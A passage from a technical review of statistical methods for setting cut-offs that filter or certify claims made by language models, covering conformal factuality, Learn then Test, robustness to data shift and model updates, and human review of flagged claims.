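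Their remedy is to let the cut-off depend on the question. They fit a regression that predicts the required cut-off from features of the question and answer, such as the topic. If the features are membership of chosen groups, the guarantee holds within each group. In the biography test, this brought the error rate close to the target in every group, by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. (An answer passed this test if it contained at most three false claims, because the scores weren't good enough to make a limit of zero useful.)

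The developer has to name the groups in advance. Adding more groups slows the calculation and means fewer claims are kept. No method can give the same guarantee for every individual question without either making strong assumptions about the data or deleting nearly every claim.

Cherian and colleagues also let the target probability vary. In one example, a user asks how often people need a shingles vaccine. Meeting a 90 per cent guarantee would require deleting almost the whole answer, but almost all of it can stay if the guarantee is lowered to 63 per cent. Their system learns from separate data which target will preserve at least 70 per cent of an answer's claims, then reports that target to the user. The reported probabilities were well calibrated.

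In the tests on medical questions, most of the stated probabilities were between 50 and 85 per cent. The researchers also combined four confidence scores, choosing the weights to keep as many claims as possible. At a fixed target of 90 per cent, the combined score kept 39 per cent of claims on average, compared with 24 per cent for the score based on repeated samples.

A stated 63 per cent is more informative than an unfiltered answer with no figure, but it still means a 37 per cent chance of at least one false claim in advice about a vaccine. Fixing the share of claims to keep lets the error rate vary, as a fixed review budget does. For medical questions, it would make more sense to set the target according to the harm of an error and accept whatever length of answer remains. Cherian and colleagues mention stricter targets for high-stakes questions as an option, but their experiments set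 the target by the share of claims kept.

The labels limit these results too. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether a reference answer supported each medical claim, and language models had written some of the reference answers. The guarantee therefore applies only to whether claims agree with those answers. A true claim can count as an error because the reference answer doesn't mention it.

### Limiting errors among accepted claims

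Developers who certify individual claims often want a different guarantee, such as a limit of 5 per cent on the share of certified claims that are false. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to choose a cut-off that meets such a limit with a stated level of confidence.

The developer lists the candidate cut-offs before looking at the labels. For each one, the starting hypothesis is that the error rate among accepted items is at or above the limit. The developer counts the errors among the accepted calibration items and calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly at the limit. A low p-value is evidence that the true rate is below the limit. After correcting for testing several cut-offs, the developer can use any cut-off whose hypothesis is rejected, and would normally choose the one that accepts the most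 items.

At 90 per cent confidence, at least nine in ten calibration sets produce only cut-offs that meet the limit. In the conformal example with 100 calibration answers, only about 55 per cent of sets met the target. The stronger assurance requires more data or a stricter cut-off.

If the true error rate is 5 per cent, the chance of seeing no errors in m independent accepted items is 0.95 to the power m. This first falls below 10 per cent at m = 45, so 45 accepted items without an error are enough to conclude with 90 per cent confidence that the error rate is at most 5 per cent. The table shows how many items are needed for other limits and for one or two errors, assuming a single cut-off chosen in advance.

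| Errors seen | At most 10% | At most 5% | At most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 45 | 230 |
| 1 | 38 | 77 | 388 |
| 2 | 52 | 105 | 531 |

A small sample can support only a weak guarantee. In the table of ten invented claims, a certification cut-off of 0.20 certified three true claims and no false ones. If half of all certified claims were false, there would still be a 12.5 per cent chance that all three were true, so the sample can't rule out an error rate of one half with 90 per cent confidence.

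Testing more cut-offs increases the number of accepted items each one needs to pass. With ten candidates, the simplest correction divides the permitted 10 per cent chance of a mistake equally among them, leaving 1 per cent each. A cut-off then needs 90 accepted items without an error instead of 45. A developer can avoid this increase by testing in a fixed order, from the strictest cut-off to the most lenient, and stopping at the first failure. The order must not depend on the calibration labels.

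The number of items required also depends on the formula for the p-value. The figures above use the exact binomial probability, as *Learn then Test* does for accepted items. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) describes a general version of the procedure that can use Hoeffding's bound instead. For m items with an observed error rate q below α, the bound on the p-value is exp(−2m(α − q)²). This bound works for many kinds of loss, but with no errors and a 5 per cent limit it requires 461 items, ten times as many as the exact calculation.

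All these counts apply only if the items are independent. If an error in a document tends to affect several of its claims, 45 certified claims from five documents provide less evidence than 45 from separate documents.

Even a correctly calculated guarantee applies only to claims from the same source. Cordon-MAS withheld all 40 planted SciFact claims in its first sample. If those claims were independent, this result would support a certification rate of at most 5.6 per cent for planted claims, with 90 per cent confidence. In the second sample, however, Cordon-MAS certified nearly all the planted claims.

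*LEC* (2025), short for Linear Expectation Constraints, limits the same error rate, but only on average. It adds 1 for each accepted error and subtracts α for each accepted item. If the expected total is zero or less, the error rate among accepted items is at most α. The method chooses the most lenient cut-off that satisfies a version of this condition on the calibration data. Its guarantee requires exchangeability and, like conformal factuality's, holds on average over calibration sets, so the error rate at an individual cut-off may exceed α.

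### When empty answers count as correct

A system can also meet a target by returning an empty answer, as it did for the high jumper. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how often useful content survives and whether the guarantee holds when the data change. They used biographies, maths problems and Natural Questions, and removed search errors from the experiment by giving the models a reference text that contained what they needed for the answer. They tested scorers from 13 open models, with 135 million to 117 billion parameters, and several smaller entailment models.

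The usual measure, empirical factuality, is the share of answers whose remaining claims are all true. An empty answer counts as true. Chen and colleagues added four measures:

- The non-empty rate is the share of answers with at least one claim left.
- Non-vacuous empirical factuality is the share of non-empty answers whose claims are all true.
- Sufficient correctness is the share of answers with enough correct information to recover the right answer to the question.
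- Conditional sufficient correctness makes the same assessment for questions on which the unfiltered answer was already sufficient.

Suppose a filter leaves 40 of 100 answers empty, and 10 of the other 60 contain a false claim. Empirical factuality is 90 per cent, because empty answers count as factual. The non-empty rate is 60 per cent, and non-vacuous factuality is 83 per cent. A user who receives a non-empty answer therefore has a 17 per cent chance of seeing a false claim, even though the system meets its 90 per cent target.

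Chen and colleagues found this problem at high targets with every scorer they compared on biographies. The filters kept few true claims and left many answers empty. Larger scoring models didn't reliably help. With a target of 95 per cent, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did as well as the 32-billion-parameter one on all three datasets. Asking for a number worked better than asking for true or false, and combining five responses worked better than using one.

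An entailment model that compared each claim with the whole reference text matched or beat the language models' stated confidence on biographies, but stated confidence kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty on maths problems. The paper says its small entailment model takes over 100 times less computation to run than gpt-oss-20b, but the estimates in its table give a factor of about 29 for one call. The factor would be nearly 150 with five responses per claim, which many of the scorers used.

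By Chen and colleagues' formula, the conditional measure divides the number of sufficient filtered answers by the number of sufficient unfiltered answers, while the unconditional measure divides it by the number of all answers. The conditional figure therefore can't be lower, whatever the filter does. Chen and colleagues note that it was always at least as high, and conclude that many failures came from the original answers rather than the filter. The ordering alone doesn't support that conclusion, but the size of the gap is informative, because it grows as more of the original answers fall short.

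The labels again add uncertainty, because a small model, GPT-5 nano, judged which claims were true. On 200 biography claims, it agreed with two graduate students 76.5 and 77.0 per cent of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (73.0 per cent). But because the students disagreed on 27 per cent of the claims, a 95 per cent guarantee based on one person's labels may not hold under another's.

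### Calibration data from another model

To test exchangeability, Chen and colleagues set the cut-off using two different calibration sets. One contained the 50 GPT-4 outputs per dataset that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled. The other contained the test model's own answers to 50 questions. The test models were Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-360M.

With the GPT-4 calibration set, the share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, especially at high targets. For Qwen3-4B, the shortfall was greatest on maths problems. Some entailment scorers stayed above the target with that model, but only by deleting many true claims. Those scorers also fell short with Llama-3.2-3B. Chen and colleagues conclude that developers need to collect calibration data with the same generator and scorer they will deploy. Developers would therefore need new labels after a routine model upgrade.

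The results don't isolate the effect of switching models. The test models had reference texts, which GPT-4 did not, and GPT-5 nano, rather than people, labelled their claims. Any of these differences could have contributed to the shortfall, and so could chance. With 50 calibration answers and a 90 per cent target, the achieved rate varies by about 4 points even when the data are exchangeable. The results still show that a developer can't assume that borrowed calibration data will work.

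### Plausible false claims in the answers

The second test used answers altered to contain more false claims than the calibration set. GPT-5 nano rewrote true claims as plausible false ones. The researchers kept a rewritten claim only if the model judged that it could have produced the claim itself. They replaced 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the true claims in each test answer and left the calibration set unchanged.

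Factuality fell sharply as the replaced share rose, for all three scoring models and on all three datasets. On maths problems, where changing one number can make a step false, it fell rapidly even with 10 per cent replaced. Setting a very high target recovered some of the loss, but the filter then deleted most of the true claims.

Part of the reason is that the guarantee is set per answer. If every answer has ten true claims, replacing 10 per cent of them with false ones puts one false claim in each answer. If half of those false claims score above the cut-off, half of the answers fail, although only one claim in ten has changed.

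Chen and colleagues then added false claims to the calibration data as well. They fixed the replaced share in the test answers at 25 per cent and tried three shares in calibration:

| Replaced in calibration | Replaced in test answers | Result on biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | factuality far below the target |
| 25% | 25% | factuality close to the target |
| 50% | 25% | target met, with very strict filtering |

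Matching the shares restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. The scorers couldn't separate the false claims from the true ones, so only high cut-offs were safe, and these removed both. The loss was greater on maths problems.

This remedy also requires the developer to know the share of false claims in advance, and an attacker can change that share. The test was milder in one respect than an attack on a document collection, because the false claims were added directly to the answers and the reference texts that the scorers could consult stayed accurate. If an attacker plants documents, the reference texts may support the false claims. A conformal cut-off loses its guarantee when an attacker responds to it, because the attacked answers are no longer exchangeable with the calibration answers.

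### Claims that depend on other claims

Filtering claims one by one can also leave gaps in an argument. Suppose a solution calculates a slope in two ways and then sets the two results equal. If the filter deletes the second calculation, the next step refers to a missing result, even though every remaining statement may be true.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. An answer is coherently factual if each claim follows from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. GPT-4o draws a graph that links each claim to the claims it relies on. At each possible cut-off, the filter removes the claims that score as too risky, then any claim that relies on a removed one. The researchers calibrate the cut-off on the resulting filtered answers.

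A developer could also calibrate the ordinary filter first and remove unsupported steps afterwards. The answers would still be coherent, but the calibration would not account for the second round of deletions, so the system would often exceed its target and discard more claims than necessary.

On maths problems, the method reached 90 per cent coherent factuality while keeping close to 80 per cent of claims, and 85 per cent while keeping nearly 90 per cent. The ordinary filter did not meet its targets when judged by this stricter standard. At a 90 per cent target, 64 per cent of the error-free outputs from each method contained the correct final answer.

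Coherent fragments were also a better starting point for a second attempt. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave GPT the filtered solution and asked it to fill in the gaps. GPT's original error rate was 28 per cent.

| Target | Errors after coherent filtering | Errors after ordinary filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 26% |
| 90% | 11% | 17% |
| 85% | 14% | 19% |

The conformal guarantee doesn't cover the completed solutions, because they contain new text. GPT-4o also had difficulty producing graphs for long solutions, and for biographies it produced meaningless graphs with circular links. That is understandable, because a person's birthplace doesn't follow from their occupation, so the method suits arguments better than lists of facts.

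*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) filters whole answers instead of deleting individual claims. The system draws several complete answers and scores each claim assuming the earlier claims in that answer are correct. An answer's score is the product of its claim scores, so an answer with ten claims at 0.95 each scores 0.60. The system discards answers below a calibrated cut-off, then chooses at random between the remaining answers and a reply that declines to answer.

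In the experiments, the model wrote 20 answers per question, and declining had a starting weight of 10 per cent. The system declines 10 per cent of the time if all 20 answers pass, 18 per cent if ten pass, and 69 per cent if only one passes. It therefore mostly declines difficult questions, whereas a claim filter tends to shorten answers to both easy and difficult questions.

The cut-off's guarantee again holds on average, provided the questions are exchangeable. The guarantee is exact when the system chooses from a fixed number of sampled answers in the same way as during calibration. For methods that sample from the model's full range of answers, it holds only in the limit as the number of calibration samples grows.

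Emmenegger and colleagues compared this approach with a version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, using Llama-3.3-70B on 682 biographies and 500 maths problems. Both met their targets on biographies. On maths problems, the filter left very many solutions incomplete at targets of 60 per cent and above. The new approach produced complete solutions more often, and among the questions it didn't decline, the share with a complete solution rose as the target rose.

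The new method did less well on biographies. GPT-5.4 rated its answers as more helpful and complete when refusals were excluded, but the filter had the higher average rating when they were included, because GPT-5.4 rated a heavily cut biography above a refusal. A slightly smaller share of the new method's non-refusals were entirely free of false claims. The system could still meet its overall target because refusals count as correct.

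## How much do results change when the cut-off, the scorer or the data change?

A conformal guarantee fixes the share of answers without a false claim, but the amount of useful text that remains can still vary widely. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured this by testing a range of thresholds on systems that search up to three times per question, using the results of each search to write the next query. Two models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, each answered 60 questions from each of three datasets.

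The system scores a claim by multiplying each retrieved document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim and taking the highest product, and higher scores are better. Rehman and Yeh randomly split the 60 questions into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results.

### What remains at stricter targets

For comparison, Llama also answered questions from HotpotQA in a plain version with a single search. Without filtering, 62 per cent of the answers contained only supported claims. The table shows what remained after filtering at five targets.

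| Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Kept claims that are supported | Non-empty answers with only supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81% | 67% | 90% | 77% |
| 85% | 72% | 53% | 91% | 83% |
| 90% | 61% | 41% | 91% | 85% |
| 92.5% | 45% | 26% | 89% | 87% |
| 95% | 21% | 11% | 87% | 89% |

At the 95 per cent target, 96 per cent of answers counted as fully supported, but 79 per cent were empty. The success rate is not very informative, because randomly splitting a fixed set of questions makes the two halves exchangeable, and the filter was therefore bound to come close to its targets on average.

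The share of non-empty answers falls steeply at the highest targets partly because the calibration sets are small. With 30 calibration answers, the targets of 90, 92.5 and 95 per cent select the 28th, 29th and 30th of the sorted safe cut-offs. Moving from the 29th to the 30th more than halved the share of non-empty answers. The 30th is the highest score of any unsupported claim in the calibration set, so a single badly scored claim determines the cut-off.

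### How a stricter cut-off can leave worse claims

When the target rose from 80 to 95 per cent, the supported share of the kept claims fell from 90 to 87 per cent. Of every 100 claims that Llama wrote, the filter kept about 67 at the lower target, of which 61 were supported, and 11 at the higher target, of which about 9.6 were supported. Raising a cut-off increases the supported share only if the additional claims it deletes are supported less often than those it keeps. Here, about 91 per cent of the 56 additional claims deleted were supported, a slightly higher share than among those kept.

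The score measures similarity, so it detects small errors poorly. A claim that repeats the words of the question but gets a date wrong can score higher than a correct claim about a side issue. Some unsupported claims therefore rank near the top, and the filter removes supported claims below them. The guarantee still holds, because an answer with no claims left counts as a success.

The fall of about 4 points could be due to chance, because only about six of the 30 test answers in each split had any claims left at the strictest target. But at that target the filter deleted five-sixths of the claims it had kept at the 80 per cent target, and the remaining claims were no more reliable.

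Results with repeated searches varied by model and dataset. Each cell gives the figures for the 80 and 95 per cent targets, in that order.

| Model and dataset | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Kept claims that are supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HotpotQA | 89% → 22% | 68% → 8% | 88% → 94% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 93% → 32% | 83% → 15% | 93% → 97% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 81% → 51% | 63% → 28% | 87% → 97% |
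| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 80% → 11% | 53% → 5% | 89% → 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 65% → 10% | 45% → 4% | 87% → 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 93% → 48% | 81% → 31% | 90% → 97% |

The kept claims improved in four of the six cases and got worse in the two with the fewest answers left, where chance has the most influence. Each model also judged whether its own claims were supported, so differences between the two models may partly reflect how strictly each one judged.

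With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, Rehman and Yeh report that 72 per cent of non-empty answers contained only supported claims at the 95 per cent target, so a user who received an answer would have a 28 per cent chance of seeing an unsupported claim. Their other figures imply a 37 per cent chance, since 9.7 of every 100 answers were non-empty and 3.6 contained an unsupported claim. The 28 per cent figure is probably lower because it is based on an average of the rates from the 100 splits, which gives splits with few non-empty answers the same weight as the others.

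### The same model with different cut-off rules

The rule for choosing a cut-off can matter as much as the error limit. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, studied models that choose between fixed options for a program. The program accepts a choice only if its probability reaches a cut-off. These choices are not extracted claims, but a system might accept claims in a similar way.

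One benchmark, CLINC-150, consists of requests to a virtual assistant, and the model has to match each request to one of 150 intents. The other, typed-decisions, contains questions about invoices, customer service, security incidents and the records of AI agents. The table shows how many decisions a commercial model called Jev could make on its own with an error limit of 5 per cent.

| How the cut-off was chosen | CLINC-150 | Typed-decisions |
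|---|---|---|
| Best value on the test items | 93% | 13% |
| Best value on separate data | 93% | 17% |
| Guarantee at 90 per cent confidence | 52.8% | 8.3% |

The cut-off from separate data gave an error rate of 5.8 per cent on typed-decisions, which was above the limit. The guarantee, which used the Learn then Test procedure, was much stricter than necessary on CLINC-150, where only 0.9 per cent of the accepted decisions were wrong. This is partly because Rafe and Das tested 50 candidate cut-offs. After correction for that many tests, a cut-off needs at least 122 accepted calibration decisions without an error, compared with 45 for a single cut-off chosen in advance.

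Jev's answers matched the reference answers for 91 per cent of the CLINC-150 requests and 73 per cent of the typed decisions, which explains much of the difference between the columns. The reference answers for typed-decisions came from another model, and when that model answered again, it matched them only 73.5 per cent of the time. Some of Jev's apparent errors may therefore come from unreliable labels, which limit how many decisions any cut-off can accept.

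### When all the probabilities are close to one

Rafe and Das also measured the confidence of one model, Gemma-4-31B, in two ways. They had it write down a probability for each option, and they calculated probabilities from how likely the model was to produce each option's label. The two methods nearly always led to the same choice, and about 94 per cent of the choices on CLINC-150 were right.

The program could accept 50.7 per cent of the requests under the guarantee when it used the written probabilities, but no candidate cut-off qualified on either benchmark when it used the calculated ones. On CLINC-150, the calculated probability of the chosen option was at least 0.999 for 96 per cent of the requests. Cut-offs of 0.90 and 0.99 would therefore both accept nearly every request, and the chosen option would be wrong for about 6 per cent of those, which is over the limit. Rafe and Das conclude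 that such scores need recalibration before a developer can set a guaranteed cut-off.

Scores that take only a few values cause a related problem. Suppose a model gives 60 of 100 claims a confidence of 0.95, another 25 a confidence of 0.90 and the remaining 15 a confidence of 0.80. Every cut-off from 0.91 to 0.95 accepts the same 60 claims, so testing only that range would make the results look stable. But a cut-off of 0.90 accepts 85. No cut-off would let a developer select only the 70 most trustworthy claims.

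*Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that six recent models, asked to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, each used only between 15 and 28 different values. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 in 68.4 per cent of cases, so any cut-off that accepts some of its answers must accept at least that share. The scores still ranked right answers above wrong ones reasonably well. A high area under the ROC curve therefore doesn't mean that a developer can set the error rate precisely.

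Scores with few distinct values can force a system to reject more than it needs to. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), the model's stated confidence took at most 12 different values, and reaching 98 per cent accuracy meant rejecting 39.7 per cent of the examples. Scores based on the probabilities that the model assigned to the digits of its stated confidence took at least 630 different values, and reached the same accuracy with 28.1 per cent rejected.

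*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found a similar difference on maths problems. Two methods based on stated confidence gave 15 and 22 usable cut-offs, while a continuous score gave 372. The continuous score was also better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so its advantage didn't come only from having more values.

Asking a model the same question several times and combining the replies is another way to get more distinct scores. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), this gave the finest control over the cut-off, but it required several calls per input and sometimes made strong models' scores worse.

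More decimal places don't help if the scores are already well spread out. Rafe and Das rounded the calculated probabilities of another model, Qwen3.6-27B, to two decimals. After rounding, the program could still accept 42 per cent of the typed decisions at the best cut-off for a 5 per cent error limit.

### Inputs that the cut-off was not set for

A cut-off can meet its error limit on expected inputs and still let through many unexpected ones. Rafe and Das tested this with 200 requests that matched none of the 150 intents in CLINC-150, so accepting any of them was a mistake. They set each model's cut-off on separate data to keep errors on legitimate requests near 5 per cent.

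| Model | Area under the ROC curve | Legitimate requests accepted | Out-of-scope requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.92 | 92% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, calculated probabilities | 0.93 | 87% | 16.5% |
| Nimble-9B | 0.92 | 66% | 3.0% |
| Kev-9B | 0.93 | 61% | 1.5% |

The area under the curve here measures how well the probabilities separate legitimate requests from out-of-scope ones. It is almost the same for all four models, but their cut-offs correspond to very different points on the curves. Jev makes few mistakes on legitimate requests, so a lenient cut-off keeps it within the limit, and that cut-off also lets in more out-of-scope requests. Kev-9B makes more mistakes and needs a stricter one. (Jev's 31 per cent is a rough estimate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 14 to 50 per cent.)

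Suppose 100 of every 1,000 requests are out of scope. At the error rates Rafe and Das measured, Jev would accept 859 requests and get 70 of them wrong, or 8 per cent. Kev-9B would accept about 550 and get 30 wrong, or 5 per cent. Choosing Kev-9B would avoid 40 wrong decisions but lose 268 correct ones, so it would be better only if a wrong decision were at least 6.6 times as bad as losing a correct one.

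Adding "out of scope" as an explicit option reduced Jev's false-acceptance rate from 31 to 19.5 per cent, and Jev still accepted about 92 per cent of legitimate requests. Some of the other models rarely chose the new option.

A cut-off can also become unsuitable when the number of options changes. Kev-9B has a built-in correction that makes its probabilities less extreme. Its developers fitted the correction on questions with few options, and on CLINC-150, which has 150 options, it raised the calibration error from 0.051 to 0.377. A cut-off that worked on the developers' questions could therefore have a very different effect on CLINC-150.

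### One shared cut-off or one per dataset

Fact-checking benchmarks provide more direct evidence about claims. *MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact, which originally combined ten datasets of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The table shows each checker's average balanced accuracy twice, once with the cut-off fixed at the midpoint of the score range and once with a separate cut-off tuned for each dataset on validation data.

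| Checker | Fixed midpoint | One cut-off per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7% | 75.1% |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 72.2% |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9% | 70.4% |
| DAE | 64.9% | 68.5% |
| SummaC-CV | 62.1% | 71.3% |

SummaC-CV ranks last of these five with the fixed cut-off but third with tuned ones. On one dataset, Factcheck-GPT, tuning raised its balanced accuracy from 53 per cent, close to guessing, to 74 per cent, so its scores were more informative than the results at the midpoint cut-off suggested. A ranking of checkers can therefore depend on how the researchers set the cut-offs.

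Tuning helped MiniCheck-FT5 much less and made its results slightly worse on four of the ten datasets. The comparison may overstate the value of separate cut-offs, because a single cut-off tuned on all the datasets together might have done better than the midpoint.

Even similar material can need different cut-offs. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, it was hard to find one cut-off that suited both of two datasets, although both consist of news summaries. Every scorer's best cut-off was higher on average for summaries of CNN articles than for XSum, a set of one-sentence summaries.

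Later work on LLM-AggreFact has continued to tune the cut-off for each dataset. *FactCG* (2025) adjusts its cut-offs to two decimal places on the validation data. Results with tuned cut-offs are not directly comparable with results at a fixed cut-off of 0.5.

The choice of dataset can affect results more than the choice of checker. In *GauntletScore* (2026), the main system's balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact ranged from 60 per cent on ExpertQA to 91 per cent on REVEAL. The three checkers tested differed by at most 11 points on any one dataset.

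*HalluScan* (2026) tested how well a cut-off for detecting answers that contain hallucinations works when developers apply it to a different subject area. Such answers were 37 times as common in one area as in another. On open-domain questions, a cut-off set on the same kind of question gave an F1 of 0.82, while one set on the area with the fewest hallucinations gave 0.41. On scientific questions, the figures were 0.85 and 0.39.

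Comparisons between subject areas are less informative, because F1 depends on how common hallucinations are. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.82 if 70 per cent of the answers contained a hallucination, but only 0.04 if 2 per cent did. Comparing two cut-offs on the same questions, as above, avoids this problem.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026), another study of decision models, found that separate cut-offs added little when the input changed, because the cut-offs set for changed data were rarely stricter than the original. It also examined changes in how often each answer was correct, with the inputs and the model's confidence otherwise unchanged. Methods that monitored confidence or the content of the inputs missed these changes, but a statistical test of how often the model gave each answer detected 95 to 99 per cent of them.

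### Keeping a cut-off after a model update

Updating a model can change its scores even if the cut-off stays the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared versions of three models that judge other models' output. Such judges change some verdicts even when the same version runs twice, but an update raised the share of changed verdicts above that level by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

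Developers can partly correct for the effects of a model update by having the new version score a set of reference items and rescaling its scores to fit. For Qwen, this raised F1 from 0.777 to 0.833. But this rescaling doesn't change the order of the items, so it couldn't correct the changes in ranking that the updates had also caused. Two versions of a model agreed less closely on the ranking than two runs of the same version did.

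*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) examined AI models that review scientific papers by estimating each paper's percentile and giving it a rating. It found that models differed both in the percentile cut-off for a higher rating and in the percentiles they assigned. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a rating of 3 instead of 2 to papers it placed above the 42nd percentile, while later Opus versions did so only above the 52nd to 58th. Two Gemini models had almost the same cut-off, at the 60th and 62nd percentiles, but one placed the typical paper at the 75th percentile and the other at about the 57th.

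Applying a cut-off to the percentiles instead of the ratings avoids the first kind of change but not the second. When the researchers asked for percentiles without a rating, the median percentile was 65 for Opus 4.6 and 41 for Opus 5.5. A cut-off at the 50th percentile would therefore have passed more than half of the papers with Opus 4.6 and fewer than half with Opus 5.5.

### Separate cut-offs for supporting and refuting evidence

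*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) tested changes in the scorer and the data. For each claim, its method returns one set of passages that may support the claim and another that may refute it. One claim in the data is that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by a certain date. Two versions of the same Wikipedia paragraph give the number as 40,625 and 40,627, so the first supports the claim and the second refutes it.

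An entailment model estimates the probability p that a passage supports the claim. The supporting set contains the passages for which 1 − p is no higher than a cut-off. Jenkins and Cardei set the cut-off by taking the lowest value of 1 − p among the genuine supporting passages for each calibration claim, then applying the same ranking procedure as conformal factuality. With a target of 90 per cent, the supporting set contains at least one genuine supporting passage for at least 90 per cent of claims, on average. This guarantee covers only claims for which the search has found such a passage, and it requires the new claims to be exchangeable with the calibration claims. The refuting set has its own cut-off and guarantee.

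The guarantee covers the sets of passages but not the verdict on the claim. If only one set contains passages, the system gives the corresponding verdict. If both do, it compares the highest probability of support with the highest probability of refutation and gives the verdict with the larger one. A developer can set a minimum margin between the two, below which the system withholds a verdict.

The cut-offs for the supporting set differed between two datasets. On VitaminC, which contains many nearly identical passages like the ones about coronavirus cases, the cut-off was 0.918, so a passage needed only an 8 per cent probability of support to be included. On FEVER, another set of claims checked against Wikipedia, the cut-off was 0.405, so a passage needed about 60 per cent.

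With a cut-off set on VitaminC, the method included a genuine supporting passage for 92 per cent of VitaminC claims. With the cut-off set on FEVER, this fell to 78 per cent, below the target of 90. On FEVER's own claims, the FEVER cut-off at first reached only 83 per cent. When Jenkins and Cardei shuffled the claims before dividing them into calibration and test sets, the figure averaged 89 per cent, so the original order had probably made the two sets different.

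They also replaced the entailment model with a weaker one and recalibrated the cut-offs on VitaminC. The method still included genuine support for 88 per cent of claims, but the supporting sets grew from 3.3 to 6.7 passages on average. The share of correct verdicts fell from 90 to 52 per cent.

When a larger margin was required, the better model withheld more verdicts, but the share of correct ones among those it gave rose from 90 to 93 per cent. With the weak model, that share fell from 52 to 36 per cent. The weak model's verdicts with the largest margins were wrong more often than its others, so the stricter requirement removed the more accurate verdicts first. The same can happen with a claim filter when unsupported claims score highest.

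Jenkins and Cardei could judge these verdicts only on the 804 VitaminC claims with evidence on one side, and 803 of those were supported. Labelling every claim as supported would have been right 99.9 per cent of the time, and nearly all of the weak model's errors were supported claims that it treated as refuted. This one counterexample shows that a stricter cut-off isn't always safer, but it doesn't establish how common the problem is.

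A small trial applied the VitaminC cut-offs unchanged to a complete question-answering system. The system wrote 194 claims, most of them remarks about information missing from the documents, and the search found no supporting passage for 176. The method still labelled 54.5 per cent of those 176 as supported. It never withheld a verdict on the 142 claims for which the search found no evidence for or against. The cut-off for support was a probability of only 8 per cent, so irrelevant passages could easily have qualified.

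## What should happen to claims in the uncertain band?

A separate "flag" verdict is useful only if the system treats flagged claims differently from rejected ones, which Cordon-MAS doesn't do. A system can leave a flagged claim out, send it to a person, look for more evidence, or state the claim with a caveat.

How flagged claims are handled can matter more than the exact cut-offs. With cut-offs of 0.45 and 0.65, the system flags two true claims and one false one out of the ten invented examples. As before, the table uses losses of 10 for using a false claim, 2 for losing a true one and 0.5 for a check.

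| What happens to the three flagged claims | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| The system uses all three | 10 |
| The system leaves out all three | 4 |
| A person who is always right checks them | 1.5 |
| A person who is wrong 10% of the time checks them | 2.9 |

Having a reviewer check the uncertain claims is better than leaving them out if the reviewer is wrong less than 18 per cent of the time. Searching for more evidence works like a human check, with its own price and error rate. The loss from including a claim with a caveat depends on whether readers heed the caveat.

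### How many claims people can check

Suppose a company's system extracts 10,000 claims a day and flags 12 per cent of them for review. At three minutes each, the 1,200 flagged claims take 60 hours to check, so the company needs eight full-time reviewers. A single reviewer can check only 160 claims in an eight-hour day, which limits the band to 1.6 per cent of the claims. The company then has to set the band's width by its review capacity, even if cut-offs calculated from losses would make the band wider.

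The time per claim matters as much as the number of claims. Barrow and colleagues' annotators made about 250 judgements an hour, and at that speed the same 1,200 claims would take less than five hours. But those annotators were judging short facts from legal documents, and a claim that depends on several pages of a medical record takes longer to judge.

If reviewers don't have time to check every flagged claim, the order they work in should depend on what happens to the unchecked ones. If the system leaves out unchecked claims, reviewers should start with those most likely to be true, because they are the most likely to pass and be included. If the system uses unchecked claims, reviewers should start with the riskiest.

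### How often reviewers are right

The cost-based cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.75 were calculated as if every check gave the right result. If reviewers are wrong about one claim in ten, the same losses give cut-offs of about 0.08 and 0.46, and the band is just over half as wide. If they are wrong at least 35 per cent of the time, review never has the lowest expected loss.

How often experts agree gives some idea of how accurate reviewers are. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, tested the citations in Chinese legal research reports written by AI systems. Two legal experts separately labelled a sample of citations to laws. They agreed on whether the law existed in all 257 cases, on how faithfully the report described the law in 80 per cent of 137 cases, and on whether the law supported the report's claim in 88 per cent of 204 cases. The sample wasn't limited to borderline citations,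 on which experts would probably agree less often.

Two reviewers can also agree on a claim and both be wrong. The two graduate students who labelled biography claims for Chen and colleagues agreed on 73 per cent of them. If they were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, each was wrong about 16 per cent of the time, which is close to the 18 per cent error rate at which checking stops being worthwhile in the example above. If they tended to make the same mistakes, each was wrong more than 16 per cent of the time.

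### Review when models disagree

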